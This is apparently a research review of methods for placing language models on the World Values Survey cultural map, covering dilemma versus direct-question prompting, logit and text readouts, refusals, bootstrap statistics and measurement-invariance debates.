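A country's score averages the answers of people who disagree with each other. If 60% of a country's respondents answer 10 on homosexuality and 40% answer 1, the country's average is 6.4. A model that assigns near certainty to the majority's side in every dilemma gets a 10. The model scores higher than the country, even though it matches the answer most people there gave, because it has no minority answers to lower its average.

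Trust is an even clearer example because the survey question has only two answers. A country can reach the end of the scale only if every respondent says that most people can be trusted, whereas a model can reach it with just 30 confident choices. If a model confidently chooses the positive pole on most of the ten questions, the projection adds up those choices and places the model outside the group of countries.

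Direct questions can have the same effect when a model always gives an extreme rating. Dang and Masud found that Qwen and Gemma were already more secular than any national average when asked directly, and Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o-mini at 6.05 on the Self-Expression axis. Forced choices make this effect more likely because they remove the middle of the scale.

Individual respondents would be a better comparison for a single model than national averages, because a model beyond the Danish average might still be well within the range of ordinary Danes. Tao and colleagues' method gives every respondent a pair of coordinates before averaging, so a researcher using direct questions could report what share of Danes are further out than the model.

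### No country has answered the dilemmas

The countries' coordinates come from direct questions and the models' coordinates from dilemmas. If Danes answered the dilemmas, they might not land where the map places Denmark. Writing $M$ for a model's position and $D$ for Denmark's, the measured difference has two parts:

$$M_{dilemma} - D_{direct} = (M_{dilemma} - D_{dilemma}) + (D_{dilemma} - D_{direct}).$$

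The first term on the right is the difference in values that researchers want to measure. The second is the effect of changing the instrument. Nobody has measured $D_{dilemma}$ for Denmark or any other country, so the two terms can't be separated. If almost everyone would choose the positive pole in these dilemmas, all three models will look too secular and self-expressive next to the human data. Comparing the models with each other is safer, since they all answered the same dilemmas.

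The 65 Vietnamese respondents answered both kinds of question, which makes a first estimate possible. Together they made 195 dilemma choices for each survey question. The share of positive-pole choices could replace P, and the same conversion and projection would then give the group a dilemma position to compare with the position from its direct answers. Dang and colleagues published only the correlations and regressions, not this comparison. An online sample of this size can't represent Vietnam, but both positions would come from the same people. A proper baseline would need representative samples from several countries at different places on the map.

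### What the bootstrap measures

Dang and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals with a bootstrap. In each of the 10,000 rounds, they draw 300 dilemmas at random from the 300, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They then recalculate the ten averages, project them and measure the distance to the country.

The comparison of a model with and without a country prompt uses the same draw for both conditions. This makes small changes easier to detect, because an unusual draw affects both distances. For example, a short prompt naming the country brought Gemma 0.23 units closer to Denmark, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.42.

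The p-value is based on the number of draws in which the distance did not fall:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\Delta_b \le 0\}}{10{,}001},$$

where $\Delta_b$ is the reduction in distance in draw $b$. They then apply the Holm correction for twelve tests per country. If the distance falls in every draw, the corrected p-value can be as low as 12/10,001, or about 0.001. All but one of their significant results have this value, so the p-values don't show which of these effects are larger or more certain.

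The bootstrap resamples only the existing dilemmas, which Gemini drafted and one team selected. If most of the trust dilemmas share a flaw, nearly every draw will contain it. Another writer might have produced dilemmas that place the models elsewhere on the map. The intervals also leave out variation across prompt templates and languages, and they treat the countries' coordinates and the projection weights as exact, although both are estimated from survey samples. New sets of dilemmas, one from a second model and one from a group of human writers, would show how much the results depend on who writes them, and would probably be more informative than another 10,000 draws.

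### The dispute over comparing countries

Researchers also disagree about whether the human scores are comparable across countries. A question may work differently in different countries, for instance because people understand "respect for authority" differently. Methodologists check for this with tests of measurement invariance, in which they model how answers relate to an underlying value in each country and see whether the relationships match. If they don't, a difference between two national averages may not reflect a difference in values.

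The survey methodologist Maksim Rudnev describes tests of measurement invariance in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016). Alemán and Woods had tested the index of self-expression values in 2015. Rudnev and Hermann Dülmer had earlier tried a similar test, but their statistical models failed to converge because the relationships among the variables differed too much from country to country.

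Welzel and Inglehart rejected this way of judging an index. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel argued that methodologists overvalue internal coherence, or how well an index's items fit together. He argued that an index without it can still be strongly linked to the outside conditions and outcomes that theory predicts.

In 2005, Inglehart and Welzel predicted the positions of 64 societies on the cultural map, 12 of them new to the survey, from income per head, the share of workers in industry or services, years of communist rule and cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe. On average, the predicted and actual positions fell within a circle covering less than 2% of the map. This is good evidence that the positions aren't noise, but weaker evidence that the questions mean the same thing everywhere, because cultural zone was an important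 part of the prediction. On the Traditional to Secular-Rational axis, cultural zone alone explained 56% of the variation, compared with 33% for the economic variables. Zone could also predict people's answers if each zone had its own shared understanding of a question.

Welzel and three co-authors later offered a technical explanation for the failed tests in *Non-Invariance?* (2021). Survey scales have fixed ends. In a country where almost everyone says God is very important, the answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate with answers to other questions as strongly as they can in a more divided country. The test would then show a difference between the two countries even if everyone understood the question the same way. The paper also found that these failures did not affect the index's links with other variables.

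In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) made three arguments in reply to Welzel and co-authors. First, Welzel and co-authors don't sufficiently justify treating the index as a sum of ingredients that need not be correlated, rather than as a sign of one underlying value. Second, statistical methods designed for ordered answer categories can handle answers near the end of a scale. Third, checking an index by its links with other variables already assumes that its scores are comparable across countries. Welzel and co-authors responded in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on closed scales produce failed invariance tests.

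The proof can show that a failed test is inconclusive, but not that the questions are comparable, so Meuleman and colleagues' last objection still seems strong. The defence that scores are linked to outside measures is also hard to extend to language models, because a model has no national income or communist past from which to predict its position. Its score would have to be linked to something else, such as the advice it gives.

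### What two axes and a national average hide

The World Values Survey claims that human belief systems reduce to the map's two dimensions. A country's position on the map does say a good deal about its other attitudes. The University of Denver page lists dozens of correlations, including one of 0.88 between Survival values and the belief that men make better political leaders. The strongest correlate of Survival values, at 0.89, is dissatisfaction with one's household finances, which a model does not have. Nobody has shown that a model's other attitudes go together as they do among countries, so a high Self-Expression score from dilemmas about petitions and trust is little evidence of its views on women in politics.

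Reducing ten answers to two coordinates also lets changes in those answers cancel out. With the approximate weights above, a model's answers could shift one standard deviation toward accepting homosexuality and one standard deviation away from signing petitions, and its position would barely move. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that unstable answers can also cancel, making a model look steadier on the map than it is. The map has no axis for some values, such as individualism and collectivism, which Dang and Masud mention. They note that a person can be collectivist at home and individualist at work.

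They also acknowledge that national averages overlook subcultures and identities that cross borders. For example, when Inglehart and Welzel needed more data on Islamic societies for their predictions, they split the Indian and Nigerian samples into Muslim and non-Muslim parts and treated the Muslim parts as separate countries. India is also one of the four target countries here, and a model's distance to it is the distance to a single point that averages over Muslims and non-Muslims.

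## What explicit survey prompting records and what it misses

Most published positions of language models on the cultural map come from a simpler method than dilemmas. Researchers ask a model the ten survey questions directly, have it answer with a number or a category, and project the written answers onto the map. Dang and Masud designed their dilemmas because they thought such answers conceal a model's values. Written answers do leave things out, but a refusal or a cautious answer can also show how the model behaves.

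### The standard procedure

Tao and colleagues set the pattern with five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Each prompt described the respondent as "an average human being" or with one of nine variants, such as "a typical person", then asked one survey question with strict instructions for the reply. When asked about homosexuality, the model had to rate it from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) without giving reasons, and the prompt ended with "Your score number:". The researchers revised the instructions for each question until the models reliably followed them. They then projected the answers for each description onto the map and averaged the resulting positions.

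Two of the questions used letters instead of numbers. For trust, option A was that most people can be trusted and option B that you need to be very careful. For petitions, option A was having signed one. Both A options are at the Self-Expression pole, and Tao and colleagues varied the description of the respondent but not the order of the options, so a model biased toward the letter A would look more self-expressive than it is. Explicit prompting needs the same check for option-order bias as the dilemmas do.

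### Models land on the self-expressive side

All five models landed on the self-expressive side of the map, close to Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. On the other axis, the models differed from one another and showed no trend over time. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a person from a named country reduced its average distance to the countries from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance to Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose to 2.43.

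Nguyen and Ahmad replicated the main result in 2026 with twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi–Chinese project. The ten models they could place on the map were all on the self-expressive side. Coordinates on that axis ranged from 0.88 for Gemma2-2B to 6.05 for GPT-4o-mini, and those on the Traditional to Secular-Rational axis ranged from −1.72 to 3.96. The replication therefore supports a general lean towards Self-Expression much more strongly than any model's resemblance to a particular country.

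The cause of the lean is still unclear. Tao and colleagues suggested that it comes from the English prompts, the training text or the developers' values. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text is the main cause, because three Qwen2.5 models, trained heavily on Chinese text, were also well into the self-expressive half. They think the short English questionnaire is a more likely cause. But they used English for all twelve models, so their results can't separate the two explanations, and Chinese models also learn from a lot of English text.

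Models lean in the same direction, but less, when they describe other people. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus how the populations of 40 countries would answer the ten questions. Claude placed countries too far towards Self-Expression by 0.04 units, GPT by 0.09 and Qwen by 0.12, while Gemini showed no such error. These errors are modest, since the average country on their map is 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named a country, the models' answers were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest survey position, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 units when the prompt named no country.

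### Refusals

Tao and colleagues report few refusals, all from GPT-3.5-turbo. For prompts that named a country, they count 2 refusals out of 1,070 on homosexuality and 30 out of 1,070 on abortion. But they also dropped Libya from that model's results because the model refused the homosexuality question under all ten descriptions of the respondent. Those ten refusals exceed the reported total of two, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Swapping the two totals would remove the contradiction.

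Refusals were more common in the small open models. Dang and Masud report that Llama-3.2-3B refused 10% of the items when a short prompt named the country, and 30% when the prompt added a detailed profile of a typical citizen. The survey had ten questions, so the model could have refused one question with the short prompt and three with the detailed one, but they don't say what the percentages are based on.

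The increase is striking because the profile contains the answers. The Indian profile, for example, describes a man named Aarav who thinks homosexuality is "rarely justifiable". Llama only had to turn that phrase into a number, so a lack of knowledge about India can't explain a refusal. More likely, the profile made trained refusals more probable by putting several sensitive statements into the prompt.

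Nguyen and Ahmad got no usable answer from Llama-3.1-8B on homosexuality or abortion with any of their 30 versions of the prompt. AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, never gave a usable answer on national pride. Readers can also tally the results for every question from the counts Nguyen and Ahmad published.

| Survey question | Unusable answers, all 12 models (of 360) | Without AceGPT and Llama (of 300) |
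|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 64 | 13 |
| Homosexuality | 51 | 6 |
| Importance of God | 44 | 17 |
| National pride | 43 | 13 |
| Happiness | 28 | 4 |
| Respect for authority | 18 | 3 |
| Post-materialism | 10 | 7 |
| Trust | 8 | 0 |
| Signing petitions | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomy of children | 0 | 0 |

Questions about abortion, homosexuality, God and national pride account for about three quarters of the unusable answers, whether or not the two models that refused most are included. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, gave a usable answer every time. The counts include replies that the software couldn't read, so some of the unusable answers are probably formatting errors. This seems likely for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose only failures were seven replies to the post-materialist question, which requires two numbers in order.

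### What a missing answer does to the map position

Each axis depends mainly on five questions, so one missing answer matters. Suppose a model would rate homosexuality 9 if it answered, and that the average across countries is 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The answer would be 2.25 standard deviations above the average and, with the earlier weight of about 0.27, would add 0.61 to the model's Self-Expression score. Substituting the country average would add nothing, and substituting the scale's midpoint of 5.5 would add only 0.14. If the model would have answered 2, either substitute would make it look too self-expressive.

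These gaps are concentrated on a few sensitive topics, so they can introduce bias, whereas random gaps would mostly add noise. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and national identity separate cultures most on the map, and that safety training therefore removes the most informative answers. Country-level correlations that Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker published in 2000 only partly support this. Importance of God correlates most strongly with its axis, but homosexuality, abortion and national pride have weaker correlations than the autonomy and post-materialist questions, which models rarely refuse. The bias can arise even if the refused questions aren't the most informative, because countries differ widely on them and some models systematically leave them out.

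Nguyen and Ahmad left Llama-3.1-8B and AceGPT off the map, which avoided inventing answers for them. The map therefore shows only models that give numerical answers about abortion and homosexuality, and these may not be typical. As an illustration, they also filled AceGPT's missing answer on national pride with a neutral value. It landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country close by. They don't endorse this position, because the neutral value makes AceGPT look more stable than it is.

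Refusals can also distort comparisons within one model. If Llama-3.2-3B answers nine questions under the short country prompt and seven under the detailed one, its two positions are calculated from different sets of questions, and part of the difference between them could come from that change alone.

The human data have similar gaps. Tao and colleagues left out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. Daryani and colleagues found that missing items were concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They kept such countries and, for each one, scored both the human data and the models' answers on only the questions that had human data. Researchers could handle a model's refusals in a similar way, by recalculating every country's position from only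 the questions the model answered. The comparison would then contain less information but no invented answers.

### Answers in the middle of the scale

Qwen answered every question in Dang and Masud's test, but 40% of its answers stayed at 5 or 6 out of 10 regardless of the country in the prompt. It is unclear which answers this percentage covers. Only three of the ten questions, those on God, homosexuality and abortion, use a ten-point scale, so they can't account for 40% of all answers. Either the percentage covers only those three questions, or the researchers first converted the other answers to a ten-point scale.

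A middle answer of 5 or 6 would be about right for Vietnam on both questions, since the researchers' own profile of the country describes God as "moderately important" and abortion as "sometimes justifiable". It would be badly wrong for Mexico on the first question, because God is "extremely important" in that country's profile. Qwen's written answers to these questions did not change between countries, so they clearly failed to follow the country prompt.

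Dang and colleagues conclude that direct prompting can mix up a model's preferences with refusal, neutrality or superficial compliance. Qwen's fixed answers support the part about neutrality, but they don't establish that the neutral answer hides a different value. The model may have only a mild preference or none.

### One answer in place of a distribution

Even a clear written answer contains less information than the probabilities behind it. Suppose a model gives the rating 10 a 40% probability and the ratings 8 and 5 a 30% probability each. Its average rating is 7.9, but at a temperature of 0, which Tao and colleagues used, the software records 10. The researcher then compares the model's most probable answer with a country's average answer, and this mismatch can look like a difference in values.

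Repeated sampling recovers the distribution slowly. Five samples usually miss an option with a 10% probability. If there is only one other option, ten samples at a temperature of 0.7 still miss it about 65% of the time. Reducing that risk below 5% takes 71 samples, or 29 at a temperature of 1.

Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models write a percentage for every answer option. They repeated each request ten times, averaged the percentages, and used those averages to calculate the mean answer. For example, a model that writes 60% for "very proud", 30% for "quite proud" and 10% for "not very proud" gets a national-pride score of 1.5. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found correlations above 0.96 between the percentages written in response to the original prompts and those written in response to reworded ones.

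Daryani and colleagues discarded refusals and malformed replies and asked again, which can hide how often a model refuses. Researchers who do this should report how often they asked again.

### The same question with a different readout

Dang and colleagues changed both the question and the readout, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss comes from written text. Shen and colleagues used the same World Values Survey questions for every readout. They asked each model these questions with and without a country in the prompt (the United States, Germany, Czechia, China, Mexico or Egypt). For each readout, they measured how much closer naming the country brought the model's answers to that country's survey results.

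Their measure of closeness is

$$a = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EMD}}{N - 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of answer options and EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the share of answers that would have to move multiplied by how many steps they would have to move. Suppose a question has four options and a country's respondents split evenly between the first two. A model that always chooses the first has an EMD of 0.5 and a score of 0.83. If a country prompt changes the model's split to 70% and 30%, the EMD falls to 0.2 and the score rises to 0.93.

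For most models, the country prompt improved the letter probabilities more than whole-answer likelihood or generated text. Generated text moved less in Falcon, Mistral and Llama-3.1-70B, and in Llama-3.2-3B it was the only readout that did not improve. Shen and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes the model's underlying behaviour but generated text doesn't capture the change faithfully.

Invalid replies, such as refusals, could also explain the difference. The researchers sampled the text at a temperature of 1, so replies that begin with an answer letter should contain each letter about as often as the letter probabilities predict. A systematic difference must then come mainly from replies that begin with something else. If naming a country makes a model refuse more often, dividing invalid replies equally among the options, as the researchers did, flattens the text-based distribution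 and can cancel a real improvement in the other replies. Llama-3.2-3B is also the model that refused up to 30% of the items in Dang and Masud's test. Reporting the share of invalid replies with and without the country prompt would show how much of the difference they explain.

Moving closer to survey data under a country prompt is only one test of a readout. Another test, predicting individual respondents' answers, favours written answers. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer from ten open models, using 32 million simulated replies to American and German political surveys. The models had to predict a real respondent's answer from a description of that person. The best method overall had the model write its choice in a fixed format, while the software blocked everything except the valid options.

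The researchers scored the predictions from 0 to 1, giving each answer option equal weight. The restricted written choice scored 0.15 higher than first-token probabilities for votes in the 2016 American election, and 0.24 and 0.22 higher for votes in two German elections. Token probabilities came close to the written methods in larger models but did badly in small ones, partly because they more often gave no valid answer. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to language models, also advises against token probabilities and recommends trying restricted written answers first.

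This evidence applies only indirectly to the 2026 dilemma studies, which used small models. Predicting a German voter's party is a different task from measuring a model's own default. On the American questions about social and cultural change, which are closest to a values survey, the advantage of the restricted choice was only 0.015 and not statistically significant. The winning method also differs from ordinary text generation because it blocks every invalid option. This prevents refusals, just as rescaling the probabilities of A and B removes them from the probing score.

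### The case for written answers

Explicit prompting works on any model that returns text, including the commercial models that most people use. Daryani and colleagues chose written percentages partly because they could apply the same procedure to all four models.

Another advantage of using the survey's wording is that interviewers have asked hundreds of thousands of people these questions, so a model's answer and a country's average at least come from the same question. Only 65 people, all in one country, have answered the dilemmas. Researchers lose part of this advantage when they paraphrase. Nguyen and Ahmad first used a reworded question about God, which made answers less stable and concealed AceGPT's refusals. They recommend keeping the original wording even when it produces gaps in the data.

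Written replies also record what a user would see. If someone asks Llama-3.1-8B whether abortion is justifiable and it declines to answer, the refusal is the behaviour that matters to that person. But few users ask for "only a score number", and Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it does in everyday conversations. People's answers to values surveys correlate with some of their behaviour, but we can't assume the same of a model.

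Assuming that a refusal hides an answer also requires evidence that the model has a stable answer. Repeated runs by Nguyen and Ahmad provide a little evidence on this. At a temperature of 1, Llama-3.1-8B gave a usable rating for homosexuality in three of ten runs, and the published standard deviation implies that the three ratings were within two points of one another. Llama may therefore have a fairly consistent rating that its refusals usually hide. AceGPT gave a usable rating for the importance of God in five of ten runs, but the standard deviation was 4.67, close to the largest possible on a ten-point scale. It seems to have no stable rating for this question, yet a method that always forces a choice would still give it a score.

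## Why dilemmas can place a model further out than direct questions

Llama, Qwen and Gemma all scored further towards Secular-Rational and Self-Expression values when they were measured by letter probabilities in dilemmas than when they answered direct questions in text. Dang and Masud reported this first, and Dang and colleagues repeated it in the later paper. The direct questions had already placed Llama near Protestant Europe, and Qwen and Gemma beyond every country's average on the Secular-Rational axis.

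Both papers show the displacement on maps, but neither reports its size with a confidence interval, because the bootstrap tests only compare dilemma conditions with one another. The models' direct positions are also uncertain, since each comes from only ten questions, compared with 300 choices for a dilemma position. Dang and Masud left Llama and Gemma out of their chart of distances for direct questions, explaining that refusals and neutral replies had prevented a valid evaluation, but their map still shows direct positions for both models.

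This displacement comes from the change of method and appears even when the prompt names no country, though it is easy to confuse with the movement that a country prompt causes. For India, Mexico and Vietnam, the two effects should mostly point in opposite directions, because switching to dilemmas moves a model away from these countries and a successful country prompt moves it closer.

### Separating the question from the readout

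Dang and Masud changed the answer scale as well as the question and the readout, since the survey questions offer up to ten ratings and the dilemmas offer two options. An experiment with four cells would separate the effect of content from the effect of the readout. Researchers would give the same model both the survey questions and the dilemmas, and record both written answers and logits for each. The scores below are invented and run from 1 to 10, with the positive pole at 10.

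| | Text | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Dilemma | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The 2026 papers contain only the cells with 6.0 and 9.0. If Q stands for a direct question, D for a dilemma, T for text and L for logits, the total displacement is

$$Y_{DL} - Y_{QT} = (Y_{DT} - Y_{QT}) + (Y_{DL} - Y_{DT}).$$

In the example, switching to dilemmas first contributes 2.0, and then switching to logits contributes 1.0. If the readout changes first, logits contribute 0.5 and dilemmas 2.5, because logits make more difference with dilemmas than with direct questions. Researchers should therefore report all four scores rather than a single split.

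Filling the two missing cells would take little compute. Each model would need ten forward passes for the survey questions and 3,000 short written replies for the dilemmas, assuming ten replies per dilemma.

Other researchers already read survey answers from probabilities. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a benchmark that scored the likelihood of every answer to World Values Survey questions. On the importance of family, for example, Google's PaLM-62b strongly favoured "very important". *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a rating scale from 0 to 5 and averages the ratings, weighted by each digit's probability. On a ten-point scale, some models split "10" into "1" and "0", so the logit of "1" covers both "never justifiable" (1) and "always justifiable" (10). Labelling the ten ratings with letters avoids this.

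The experiment also needs a control for the answer scale, such as a direct question that asks whether homosexuality is justifiable (A) or not justifiable (B). The next table gives the predictions of six explanations, relative to an ordinary survey question answered in text. These predictions assume that refusals pull a direct score towards the middle.

| Explanation | Direct question, logits | Dilemma, text | Dilemma, logits | Two-option direct question, text |
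|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete cases force a trade-off | Same | Further out | Further out | Same |
| Dilemmas trigger fewer refusals | Further out | Further out | Further out | Same |
| Situations bring in other considerations | Same | Either direction | Either direction | Same |
| The written options favour one side | Same | Further out | Further out | Same |
| Two options remove the middle | Same | Further out | Further out | Further out |
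| Logits and rescaling exaggerate | Further out | Same | Further out | Same |

Trade-offs, other considerations and slanted options can all produce the same pattern, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Researchers would have to vary the dilemmas to do that.

### Refusals and letter probabilities

Refusals can't explain the whole shift, because Qwen answered every direct question and the dilemmas still placed it further out. Refusals could matter for Llama, but its published refusal rates come from runs with a country prompt, so they don't show how many answers were missing from the data behind its default position.

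As with the survey questions, logits can place a model much further out than text only if many of its replies begin with something other than a letter, such as a refusal or an explanation. If the replies are single letters, sampling text at Dang and colleagues' temperature of 0.7 would give a more extreme result than the logits, raising a P of 0.82 to almost 0.90.

Agreement between a model's answer probabilities and its written answers varies widely. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), which asked models to rate general statements, Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable answer for 95% to 99% of the items, while OLMo, an open model from another developer, did so for as few as 58%. Yet *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found close agreement for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on American opinion polls, with an average distance of only 0.034 between its letter probabilities and its answers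 in 100 written replies. The Qwen result suggests that the choice of readout has a small effect for the related 4-billion-parameter model in the 2026 papers, but only a test with the dilemmas can confirm it.

Letter probabilities tend to be much more concentrated than human answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) gave World Values Survey questions to three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters and measured the spread of answers by entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability. The human answers had an average entropy of 0.766, and the letter probabilities had averages between 0.17 and 0.51. If these figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, the human average matches a split of about 78/22 between two options, and the models' averages match splits ranging from 97.5/2.5 to 89/11.

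A model can give 95% of its probability to a rating of 5 and still score in the middle of the scale, but with only two options, the same concentration puts its score near one end. The readout therefore probably matters most in combination with the two-option scale. Liu and colleagues compared the letter probabilities with percentages that the models wrote out, so their results don't show that logits are more extreme than ordinary written answers.

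Written answers can change just as much depending on how the software chooses each token. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, turned World Values Survey questions into 143 prompts for four models and compared the answers with national averages. When Mistral reasoned before answering, the mean squared difference from American answers was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 when the software always chose the most probable token. The largest difference between any two countries in the comparison, Germany and Iran, was only 0.069. The experiment's text cells therefore need many sampled answers.

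*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing comparison of readouts for concrete situations. The researchers wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. Models rated each restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), and the researchers took the ratings from the probabilities of the digits where they could. The models also responded in paragraphs, which GPT-4.1 graded on the same scale. The two methods agreed well for Qwen 2.5 72B and poorly for Llama 3.3 70B.

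Samway and colleagues also collected ratings from four people on 20 of these scenarios. No model's ratings differed significantly from the human ones, but the paragraphs written by nine of the eleven models did, mostly because they endorsed restrictions more often. The human sample is tiny, and writing a paragraph is a different task from giving a number, but the paragraphs were further from the human answers than the ratings were. One would expect the opposite if token probabilities always exaggerated.

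### Removing the middle of the scale

A two-option scale can place a model further out without any change in its attitude, because a mild preference is enough to settle every choice. Many models take a neutral option when they can. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on pairs of abstract values and on dilemmas about risky behaviour by AI systems, once with a forced choice and once with "equal preference" and "depends" as extra options. Gemma-3-4B, one of the three models in the cultural dilemma papers, chose "equal preference" in about 70% of cases. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still took a side. If Gemma is similarly neutral on cultural dilemmas, its position on the map depends largely on choices it would not make if it had a neutral option.

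Forced choices are still informative. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values by each model's abstract answers and again by its dilemma choices. Allowing neutral answers only to the abstract questions raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so its dilemma choices agreed well with the abstract preferences it stated when it could also answer neutrally. When neutral answers were allowed in both tests, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, partly because few decisive choices remained.

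Psychologists face a similar problem with people. On a rating scale, some respondents stay near the middle and others agree with every flattering statement. A forced choice between two equally flattering statements prevents both habits, but it records only which statement a person prefers, not how strongly. Forced choice is therefore poor for measuring distance on a map, even though it is good for finding the direction of a preference.

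Dang and colleagues argue that forced choice also gives more stable measurements of language models. But one of the two papers they cite for this, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, found strong position bias, which is a reason to distrust multiple-choice answers.

### Concrete cases and trade-offs

When a model rates values separately, it can rate both obedience and independence highly, but in a dilemma about a disobedient child it has to choose between them. Economists make a related distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by treating answers to abstract prompts as stated preferences and choices in detailed scenarios as revealed ones. The term "revealed" fits only loosely, because the model loses nothing by choosing an option in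 an imaginary scenario.

The most direct evidence that dilemmas produce stronger cultural scores is in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 200 prompts about individualism and about deference to hierarchy to GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE Bot, and scored the written answers from −2 to 2. Some prompts were dilemmas, some asked the model to judge a person's behaviour, and some were unfinished sentences that tested associations.

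| Type of prompt | GPT-4, average score ignoring sign | ERNIE Bot, average score ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Judgment of a scenario | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| Unfinished sentence | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The dilemma scores are more than 50% higher than the sentence scores for both models. All the answers were text, so the use of logits can't explain the difference. But Fenech-Borg and colleagues tested only two models and asked each question once, at a temperature of 0.7. They also asked no direct survey questions, so the study doesn't compare dilemmas with direct questions. The dilemmas differed from the other prompts in topic as well as format. They forced a choice, and the lack of a middle option could produce the same result as a trade-off.

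Concrete wording can also change people's answers. When Muthugala and colleagues piloted their survey of Sri Lankan values, many respondents said "political freedom" was not very important but endorsed it more strongly when a scenario described it. The researchers suspect that the term was unfamiliar. They give no figures for the difference. In the full survey, only 43% endorsed political freedom. Unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain the models' answers, because such terms appear many times in their training data.

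*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that abstract and concrete answers can differ widely in people too. Its dataset, Re3Culture, comes from more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants first completed a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction. They then chose realistic situations that they considered important and distinctive in their culture, ranked the values that mattered in each one, and wrote what they thought the right response was.

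A language model mapped these rankings onto the ten questionnaire values. For each pair of values that a person had ranked differently in a situation, the researchers then checked whether the two values were in the same order in the questionnaire. They were about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The link between the situational and questionnaire rankings is very weak, though some of the mismatch may come from errors in the mapping.

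Dang and colleagues found stronger links for some questions in their Vietnamese survey. Each of their dilemmas targeted one survey question, while the Re3Culture situations could involve any of the ten values. Together, the two studies suggest that direct questions and concrete cases agree only when someone has written the case to match the question, and sometimes not even then. A gap between a model's two positions is therefore unsurprising, and a hidden set of values isn't needed to explain it. But Re3Culture compares the order of values, not how extreme the answers are, so it can't explain why all three models moved outwards.

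Dang and colleagues also appeal to situational judgment tests, in which people read about a situation, often at work, and say what they would or should do. Employers use these tests to select staff, and psychologists check them against outcomes such as later job performance. Dang and colleagues cite 2014 work by Rockstuhl and others, who used such tests for intercultural situations and asked people how they understood the situation as well as how they would respond. The letter probabilities record only the response. Even if situational judgment tests have a good record, a new set of dilemmas still needs its own check against an outside measure.

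### Circumstances and the wording of the options

The details of a situation can change an answer even when the value at stake stays the same. In Samway and colleagues' study, models accepted restrictions on rights more readily during a natural disaster than during civil unrest or in ordinary times. Dang and colleagues cite a 2001 brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and others as evidence that dilemmas elicit choices more directly than abstract ratings do. But that study compared different kinds of dilemmas, and its starting point shows how much answers depend on the particular case. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it for the same result.

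Yao and colleagues found that the topic can reverse people's priorities. Conformity had more weight than self-direction in situations about law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but self-direction had far more weight than conformity in situations about personal life choices (0.361 to 0.115). A test set with many personal choices would probably make the same people look more self-expressive than one with many legal cases.

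The same choice can also come from different values. Two Re3Culture participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore emphasised accurate, verifiable information, while the one from China emphasised public safety and social order. They would get the same score on a two-option dilemma. The religious-holidays dilemma also has this weakness.

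Such considerations can move the model's score further out only if they favour the positive pole in most dilemmas, as fairness or respect for individual choice might. Researchers could test this by writing pairs of dilemmas about the same value in which fairness supports opposite poles. If the model chooses the fairer option in both dilemmas, the score doesn't measure religiosity or respect for authority.

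Gemini's wording may also have made one option slightly more attractive, which the raters' pass-or-fail check could easily have missed. Evidence from people suggests that wording and general quality can outweigh values. Yao and colleagues analysed feedback from PRISM, an earlier dataset in which people from many countries compared replies from language models, often on controversial topics. People cited agreement with the reply's values as a reason for their preference in only 11.4% of the feedback, while they mentioned helpfulness in 55.7%. Even for the pairs whose values differed most, they mentioned values in only 10.4% of the feedback.

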